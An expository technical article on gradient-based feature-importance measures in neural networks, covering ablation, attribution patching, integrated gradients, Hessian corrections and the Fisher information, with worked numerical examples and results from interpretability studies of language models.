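# Gradient-Based Measures of Feature Importance in Neural Networks: The Empirical Fisher and Its Alternatives

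## What an importance score is supposed to measure

A feature-importance score measures how much a neural network's output depends on one part of its input or of the network itself. Engineers use such scores to choose which parts of a network they can delete to make it smaller and faster. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use them to find the few internal units behind a particular behaviour. The scores also have legal uses. An American lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that those reasons have to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

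Many widely used scores come from gradients, which take little compute to calculate. They include the gradient itself, the gradient multiplied by the activation, integrated gradients (an average of gradients along a path from a reference value) and the empirical Fisher, which averages squared gradients over labelled data. These formulas approximate different things, so we need to settle what the empirical Fisher ought to measure before we can judge it as a measure of importance. Li and Janson proposed one of the more careful definitions of importance in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), but they concede that it is not entirely precise and that there may be no rigorous way to prove any one measure is the right one.

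### Networks, losses and features

The networks considered here turn an input into a probability for each of several possible outputs. These outputs are classes for an image classifier and tokens, the words and word fragments that could come next, for a language model. The last layer produces one raw number per output, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. For example, a network with three classes and logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

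Training lowers a loss, which measures the network's error on examples that come with a correct output, called the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. In the three-class case, it is 0.36 if the label is the first class and 2.30 if it is the third. A gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, or of another output, with respect to many quantities. These can be the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the activations, which are the values that the network's units take on a given input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

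A feature here is anything that receives an importance score. It can be a coordinate of the input, such as a pixel or a token, or something inside the network, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space, or an attention head, the sub-unit that carries information between token positions in a transformer (the standard architecture of language models). Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. They supply thousands of such directions, and each of their units is called a latent. Individual weights and connections between units also count as features. In the three-class example, the feature is an imaginary unit that adds 1 to the first logit and does nothing else.

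### Removal as the reference measurement

The size of a feature's weights is a poor guide to its importance. A unit with large outgoing weights may have no effect on the output, because its effects cancel in later layers or because the units it feeds are already saturated. Mozer and Smolensky showed a related failure in *Skeletonization* (1988) with a small four-input network. The first input determined the answer completely, while the others correlated with it at 0.6, 0.2 and 0. After training, the connection strengths followed the same pattern, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Yet removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others hardly changed it.

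They therefore defined the relevance of a unit as the error without it minus the error with it. Interpretability researchers call this kind of removal an ablation and use it to check scores that take less compute. Correlations between a feature's activity and the output can mislead, just as weights can. For example, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen ranked latents in the language model Gemma-2-9B by a statistical measure of how each one's activity varied with the model's output. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, as an illustration.

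### Three effects of a removal

Removing a feature changes many things at once, and an importance score has to measure one of them. Statisticians call the quantity being measured the estimand, and the procedure that approximates it from finite data the estimator.

One possible estimand is the change in the whole output distribution. The usual measure is the KL divergence, $\sum_y p_y \ln(p_y/q_y)$, where $p$ is the intact network's distribution and $q$ is the distribution after removal. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the three-class example, removing the feature lowers the first logit from 1.95 to 0.95. The probabilities become 0.462, 0.359 and 0.179, which gives a KL divergence of 0.116 nats (units of natural logarithm).

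The change in the loss, by contrast, can be positive or negative, depending on the label. If the label is the first class, removing the feature raises the loss by 0.416. If it is either of the others, the loss falls by 0.584. If the labels occur exactly as often as the network predicts, the average change is 0.7 × 0.416 − 0.3 × 0.584, or 0.116, which is the KL divergence again. But if the first class is correct only half the time, the same removal lowers the average loss by 0.084, while the KL divergence does not change. The two estimands agree when the model's probabilities are right but can differ otherwise.

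Removing part of a real network can improve it. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), removed each of 96 attention heads from the encoder of a translation model. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. Someone who wants a smaller network that still performs well has reason to prefer the loss. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, scores a head by the expected rise in loss when the head is off. There is reason to prefer the KL divergence when the goal is to explain the network as it is. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that alters its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise is important when measured by the KL divergence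 but not when measured by the loss. They also make the practical argument that comparison with the model's full distribution provides much more information per input than a single label does.

Researchers who study one behaviour often choose a narrower metric, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, which is also signed. In the example, removal lowers the difference between the first and second logits by exactly 1 and doesn't change the difference between the second and third. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics conflict, because the parts of a transformer add fixed amounts to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that damage to a model can look like improvement, because if the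 model favours the wrong answer, anything that pushes it towards uniform guessing raises the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject stood out much more when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

### What takes the removed feature's place

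A network needs some value for every feature in order to run, so every ablation replaces the feature's value with another. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the feature's average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another input drawn at random. Some researchers instead choose a matched input that differs only in the detail of interest, such as a prompt about the Louvre in place of one about the Colosseum. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones.

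An ablation score can depend as much on the value substituted for the feature as on the feature itself. If the unit in the three-class example adds 1 to the logit on this input but 0.5 on average, mean ablation removes only 0.5, and the KL divergence is 0.028 nats instead of the 0.116 nats from zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing makes zero a neutral value for an activation. Still, the choice between zero and the mean sometimes makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the damage from zero ablation and from mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the language models tested, whose average activations lie near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often do not.

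Li and Janson explain the disagreement by dividing the damage into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the feature carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute, which may carry false information about the input or put the network in a state it never met in training. For example, a classifier might rely on one feature to tell two inputs apart with certainty. Deleting the information should leave it answering fifty-fifty, with a loss of 0.69 nats, but inserting the other input's value makes it certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson also tested GPT-2 small on a task where it must name the right person in a sentence about a gift. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. Optimal ablation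 has the smallest effect of any uninformative substitute by construction, so only the size of the gap, which is large, is informative.

Redundancy distorts removal in the opposite direction, because if either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing. Language models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Removing heads one at a time is also a weak way to find the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that single removals identified backup heads in GPT-2 small with an accuracy between 0.603 (zero ablation) and 0.753 (mean ablation), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablation is the reference because nothing better is available, and its results hold only for the particular substitute used in place of the removed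 feature.

### The gate and its derivative

Ablation is also slow, since each feature needs its own pass through the data. Mozer and Smolensky avoided the expense with a device that many later methods share. Imagine a gate, a multiplier $m$ on the feature's activation $a$, so that the rest of the network receives $ma$. At $m = 1$ the network is intact; at $m = 0$ the feature has gone. The gate derivative is

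$$g = \left.\frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = a\,\frac{\partial \ln p_y}{\partial a},$$

the activation times the gradient, summed over activations if the feature has several. For a weight, the weight itself takes the place of $a$. One backward pass gives $g$ for every feature at once. If the substitute is some value $r$ instead of zero, $a - r$ replaces $a$ in front of the gradient, and the result is the formula known as attribution patching.

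A positive $g$ means that closing the gate slightly would raise the loss, so the feature supports the output that occurred. In the three-class example, the derivative of $\ln p_y$ with respect to the first logit is $1 - 0.7$ if the first class occurs and $0 - 0.7$ otherwise, so $g$ is 0.3 for the first class and −0.7 for the other two. The quantity $g$ is random and varies with the output and, over a dataset, with the input. The main scores that researchers compute at the intact network are summaries of $g$.

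| Summary of $g$ | Outputs taken from | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, $\mathbb{E}[g]$ | Labels in the data | Activation times gradient, or first-order score |
| Mean absolute value, $\mathbb{E}\lvert g\rvert$ | Labels in the data | Absolute first-order score |
| Mean square, $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ | Labels in the data | Empirical Fisher |
| Mean square, $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ | The model's own predictions | Fisher information |

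In a plain mean, positive and negative values cancel. If the three classes occur as often as the network predicts, the mean of $g$ is zero, even though removing the feature lowers the first class's probability from 0.7 to 0.462. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value was crucial for this reason when they ranked attention heads, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) justifies the same formula the same way. Squaring also prevents cancellation, and it gives more weight to rare large values.

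The square is also used to estimate several different quantities. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), use it to approximate the squared change in the loss, which they chose as their definition of importance because some removals lower the loss. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) uses half the mean square over real data to estimate the rise in the loss, although this estimate can never be negative, even when the loss falls. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) scores heads by the Fisher entries of their gates. When outputs are drawn from the model, half the mean square approximates the KL divergence of a small change. Picozzi builds on this relation in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026). The same formula can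 estimate one of these three quantities well and another badly.

A score can describe a single input or a whole dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat the effect on one input as a random draw and the average effect over all relevant inputs as the quantity to estimate. When they measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. An average hides this variation, so a feature that has a large effect on one prompt in a hundred can score the same as one that has a small effect on all of them.

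### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well a score predicts the effect of removing or changing a feature. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this checkable by requiring the scores to predict the observed effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states, which many ablations of ordinary networks would not satisfy.

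Tests of faithfulness can conflict. Infidelity, a standard test, perturbs the input at random, predicts each change in output by multiplying the perturbation by the scores, and averages the squared prediction error. Sufficiency keeps only the top-scoring features and measures how far the output falls. Comprehensiveness deletes those features instead and measures the same drop. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Redundant features easily cause such conflicts. If either of two words is enough to determine the prediction, an explanation that names one of them is perfectly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is zero because deleting that word has no effect.

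Stability is how little a score or ranking changes when the data, training seed or analysis choices change. Méloux and colleagues distinguish sensitivity to the data sample, which they call variance, from sensitivity to the method, which they call robustness. They note that the usual faithfulness checks cover neither.

A score can be stable without being faithful. If we scored features by the order in which they appear in the network, the ranking would stay the same under any change of data or seed, but it would predict nothing. Some published methods have come close to this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work from 2018 on explanation methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the network's weights.

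The three-class feature is an example of the opposite case. Suppose its score is the measured change in loss when the feature is removed, computed on one label drawn at the model's own frequencies. This score is perfectly faithful to the removal because it is the removal's effect on that label's loss. But it equals 0.416 on seven draws in ten and −0.584 on the other three, so the same feature can look useful on one draw and harmful on the next.

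## First-order scores and their corrections for curvature

Ablating features one at a time is impractical in a large model because each ablation requires a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. First-order scores avoid these runs by treating the output as a linear function of each feature and using the slope at the intact network to predict the effect of removing that feature.

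### Gradient, gate derivative and attribution patching

Let $M$ be the output of interest, such as the loss or the difference between two logits, and let $a$ be the feature's activation. If we replace $a$ with another value $r$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$M(r) - M(a) = (r-a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}(r-a)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2} + \dots$$

The raw gradient is only the derivative $\partial M/\partial a$. Attribution patching is the whole first term, with $r$ taken from another input. When $r$ is zero, the first term is activation times gradient with its sign reversed, which equals the gate derivative $g$ if $M$ is the loss. Scoring every feature on one pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

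Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced, scores connections instead of components. Each component of a transformer takes as input the sum of the outputs of earlier components. To patch the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, we change $u$'s output only in $v$'s input. The score is therefore the change in $u$'s output times the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. By the chain rule, the scores of all the connections leaving $u$ add up to the score of $u$. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. However, such scores can vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

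The raw gradient depends on the units of the feature. Suppose we multiply a neuron's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network's outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to that activation becomes 100 times smaller. In the three-class example, the gradient of the log-probability falls from 0.3 to 0.003 when the first class occurs. The gate derivative stays at 0.3 (1 × 0.3 before the change and 100 × 0.003 after it) because a gate is a proportion and has no units.

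The gate derivative depends on where zero lies. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 293 kelvin, so the gate derivative is almost fifteen times as large in kelvin, even though the gradient per degree is the same on both scales. Attribution patching uses the difference $r - a$ and so avoids this problem as well. The raw gradient remains a reasonable measure of how much the output responds to a small change of fixed size, provided that the features share a unit, as pixels do.

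### Saturation

The gradient at the intact network can be close to zero even when the feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero, although setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

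First-order scores can also understate a feature's importance when the classifier is confident. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, and one feature contributes 10 to that class's logit, the gate derivative is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. But removing the feature lowers the probability to 0.043 and raises the loss by 3.14.

Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier, for thirty random images at brightness levels from black to full. As brightness increased, the output levelled off for every image, and for most it did so at or below a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the final softmax was not the only cause. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera", most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera. Blacking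 out regions to the left of the camera and above it slightly raised the network's score for the label, from 0.994 to 0.997.

Each attention head in a transformer has its own softmax, which turns the match between a "query" and the "key" of each earlier token into a set of weights. If one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change to the query has almost no effect, but a query from another prompt may shift the weight to a different token. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, it recovered many important queries and keys that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low.

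### Cancellation

Signed scores can also cancel when averaged over prompts, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first, as Michel and colleagues did. This changes what they estimate, because they define true importance as the absolute value of the average effect, which is zero for a feature that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half. They accept the resulting false positives because they later ablate the top-ranked features, which exposes any that do not matter but would not find a feature that the score missed.

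Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, and a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 11% gives a total of about zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. The method helps less over a large set of prompts, since near-perfect cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on the next.

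### The vanishing mean gradient

The mean gradient of the loss is least informative in a well-trained model. Closing a neuron's gate has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights in proportion. At convergence, the gradient of the average training loss with respect to the weights is zero, so the mean of $g$ over the training data is zero for every neuron, however important it is. If training also penalises large weights, by adding $\lambda/2$ times the sum of their squares to the loss, the mean of $g$ is instead $\lambda$ times the sum of the neuron's squared outgoing weights. The first-order score then measures only the size of those weights, which is a poor guide to importance.

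In the three-class example, if the first class is correct with frequency $f$, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is $f - 0.7$, while the exact change is $f - 0.584$. The estimate is therefore too low by 0.116 for every $f$.

| How often the first class is correct | First-order estimate | With the second-order term | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (as the model predicts) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
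| 50% | −0.200 | −0.095 | −0.084 |
| 40% | −0.300 | −0.195 | −0.184 |

When the first class is correct 40% of the time, the first-order score has the right sign but overstates the fall in loss by more than half. The error is 0.116 in every row because the labels affect only the slope of the loss, not its curvature. The second-order term is half the second derivative, 0.7 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.105, which here is also half the feature's Fisher information. Adding this term removes about nine-tenths of the error.

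### Integrated gradients

Another way to allow for curvature is to average the gradient over the whole route from a baseline to the actual input. For an output $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient of coordinate $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores add up to the total change in the output, a property known as completeness. To prove it, let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The chain rule gives

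$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the integrated gradients on the right and, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, $h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left.

For the saturated function above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying its average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. In the three-class example, the probability of the first class falls from 0.7 to 0.462 as the gate closes and averages 0.584 along the way. With calibrated labels, the integrated score is 0.7 − 0.584 = 0.116, which is exact.

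In practice, a sum over finitely many points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total score within 5% of the true change in the model's output, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with this change and using more points if the two are not close.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Ablation gives each a score of 1, because setting either to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shapley–Shubik gives each ½, because it averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring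 one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

The argument for using a straight-line path in integrated gradients is symmetry. Among methods that use a single path, only the one with a straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs that have equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that such results fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions.

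The baseline matters at least as much as the path. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the object in the picture is a black camera. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. The second condition is needed because an image of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and if it were used as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. Some researchers average over random baselines instead. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then sum to the output minus the mean output over those baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists among the method's properties that the scores stay the same if we shift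 and stretch the input and the baseline together and adjust the model to match, so changing the units of the input doesn't affect them.

One way to apply integrated gradients to hidden neurons is to move the input along a straight line and track the neurons' values, which usually follow a curve. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, tested this version on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first layer, the mean error was 458 for integrated gradients and 457 for a single gradient times the difference from the baseline. The two methods were equally close in the second layer. They warn against generalising from this result because they measured the output before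 the final softmax, which avoids one source of saturation.

The other way is to move one component at a time and hold the rest fixed. The integral then equals the exact effect of patching that component, but it needs a forward and a backward pass at every point, whereas exact patching needs only one forward pass per component.

### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) try to correct the gradient without adding forward or backward passes. Their method, relevance patching, has the same form as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method of explaining predictions. In most layers, this means running an ordinary backward pass while treating certain nonlinear factors as constants.

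One of these factors comes from GELU, the activation function in many transformers. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Relevance patching treats $\Phi(z)$ as a constant, so its coefficient is $\mathrm{GELU}(z)/z$, the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = -1$, the average slope is 0.159 but the gradient is −0.083, so using the gradient to estimate the effect of setting $z$ to zero gives the wrong sign.

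Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each token to a standard size, causes a more extreme error. Halving everything that enters the last normalisation does not change its output, so the gate derivative of that whole input is zero, although the network could predict nothing without it. Relevance patching treats the scaling factor as a constant, which makes the derivative non-zero.

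Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 prompts in which the model must name the recipient of a gift. They measured agreement with exact patching by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship. For the outputs of the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention, the correlation rose from 0.195 with attribution patching to 0.992 with relevance patching in GPT-2 small, and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, it rose from 0.753 to 0.968 in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching was accurate for most attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better on them than relevance patching, at 0.979 against 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, relevance patching reached only 0.549 to 0.622, and attribution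 patching did worse.

These correlations are good evidence about which components matter more than others, but they do not test the size of the scores, since scores ten times too large would have the same correlation. Relevance patching also requires choosing rules for each type of layer. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that layer-wise relevance propagation violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. Relevance patching has the same weakness because it uses the same rules.

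### The Hessian correction

Zhang and Wang estimate the error of attribution patching directly. They write the change in a component's activation as a vector $\delta$ and split the exact effect of the patch into three terms:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. In the second, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ (unrelated to the normal probability above) is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$ in size, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change between $a$ and $a + \delta$. When Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points along each patch, the resulting bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points can miss where the Hessian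 changes fastest.

Their reliability score is the size of the Hessian term relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\lvert\delta^\top H\,\delta\rvert}{2\,\lvert\nabla M\cdot\delta\rvert}.$$

A score near zero suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means curvature could cancel or double it. In the three-class example with the first class correct 40% of the time, the score is 0.105/0.30, or 0.35, and the actual relative error is 0.39. With calibrated labels the estimate is zero, so Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite and always flag the component. They tested a threshold of 0.3 on 3,600 records of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. It flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the estimates it flagged were false alarms. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when they excluded the quarter of components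 with the smallest patches.

To correct an estimate, they add the Hessian term. This does not require the full Hessian. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiate the result, which gives the product $H\delta$ in a second backward pass. When the patch is large, a single correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides it into $K$ equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each one:

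$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right],\qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

The bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the three-class example with calibrated labels, one step gives 0.105 and two steps give 0.114, against an exact value of 0.116.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, and that earlier fixes fell short because they dealt only with curvature at the component itself. In the three-class example, the feature acts linearly on a logit, and all the curvature comes from the softmax that follows. For neurons in three model families, they compared the second derivative of the network's output with $f''(z)$, the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function. The output's second derivative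 was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750%.

This is convincing for attention heads, whose outputs enter a linear layer and therefore have no local curvature, but less so for neurons. By the chain rule, a neuron's local contribution to the curvature is $f''(z)$ times the gradient of $M$ with respect to the neuron's output, and the correction they tested leaves out that gradient. Their own measurements also suggest that the activation function matters. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function but only 4.3% when they patched them after it. Kramár and colleagues patch after the function for this reason, and other researchers who score neurons can avoid most of the error by doing the same.

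### Accuracy across models

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models from five families. The tasks were naming the recipient of a gift, completing a fact, and continuing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the mean error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The version of integrated gradients used here moves one head at a time, with ten points.

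| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step Hessian | Five-step Hessian | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
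| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |
| *Backward passes per head* | *1* | *2* | *10* | *10* |

The corrections work very well on the naming task in most models, but in Pythia-410M the patches are so large that a single-step correction more than doubles the error. The multi-step version avoids this problem. With equal compute, it tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and beat it on the other two.

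The results on facts are harder to interpret. Integrated gradients for a single head converge to the exact effect of patching it as the number of points grows, so their error should approach zero. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, the error of both integrated gradients and the five-step correction stops falling at about 41%. In Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients on the naming task was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Curvature is unlikely to explain the gap when two different approximations to the same integral agree with each other but not with the reference, and Zhang and Wang do not identify another cause.

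Better estimates also made little difference to the overall ranking of heads, raising the rank correlation with exact patching by at most 0.015 in the tests, but the ranks of individual heads changed a lot. One head in GPT-2, known to detect repeated names, ranks seventh on the naming task, with a true effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. For sparse autoencoder latents in two layers of the same model, the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, so a correction could hardly improve their order.

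### Correction or direct measurement

Zhang and Wang recommend the one-step correction for models with 8 billion parameters or more. At that scale, it took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, whereas they estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days. Exact patching is the more relevant comparison, though, because it has no approximation error and needs only one forward pass per head, which takes less compute than the correction's two backward passes per head.

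A curvature correction can save compute by batching, which means computing a single Hessian-vector product for all the heads at once and reading off each head's share. But head $i$'s share is $\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other head as well as its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, a head's combined interactions with the other 1,151 heads were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature.

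Exact patching was also faster in their timings. In Gemma-2-9B, patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, while the five-step correction took about 169 seconds for just 256 neurons. On the naming task, applying the one-step correction to 256 neurons reduced the total error from 1.47% to 1.32% of the total effect in 19 seconds. Exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates reduced it to 1.29% in 2.6 seconds.

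Zhang and colleagues also propose using exact patches to correct the other estimates. Errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign, so they patch a sample of 64 neurons, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the error on the naming task to 0.95% in 2.7 seconds. A related method measures each attention head's typical error on 50 earlier groups of prompts and uses it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new groups. It cut the error of those averages by 75% to 79% on facts in two models but raised it by 52% on the naming task in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. The increase probably occurred because the researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its errors there were not typical of its errors on other prompts.

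## Fisher information as a measure of output change

First-order scores can estimate the change in a loss or a logit difference, but not the KL divergence. The divergence is zero for the intact network and never negative, so it is at its minimum there and its slope is zero. As Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes*, a first-order attribution of the change in the whole distribution would therefore give every feature a score of zero. To estimate the divergence, we need the second-order term of the Taylor series, whose coefficient is the Fisher information.

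### Deriving the score

Suppose we lower a feature's gate from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. Let $g$ be the gate derivative of $\ln p_y$, as before, and let $h$ be the second derivative. The KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability when outputs follow the intact network's own predictions:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\ln p_y(1) - \ln p_y(1-\varepsilon)\big] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_p[g] - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_p[h] + \dots$$

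Both averages simplify because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $g = p_y'/p_y$, its average is $\sum_y p_y'$, the derivative of a constant, which is zero. The second derivative is $h = p_y''/p_y - g^2$. The average of $p_y''/p_y$ is also zero, for the same reason, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_p[g^2].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_p[g^2]$ is the Fisher information of the gate. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ removes the feature, so half the Fisher information estimates the resulting divergence. In the three-class example, the Fisher information is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × (−0.7)² = 0.21, so the estimate is 0.105 nats, compared with an exact divergence of 0.116 nats.

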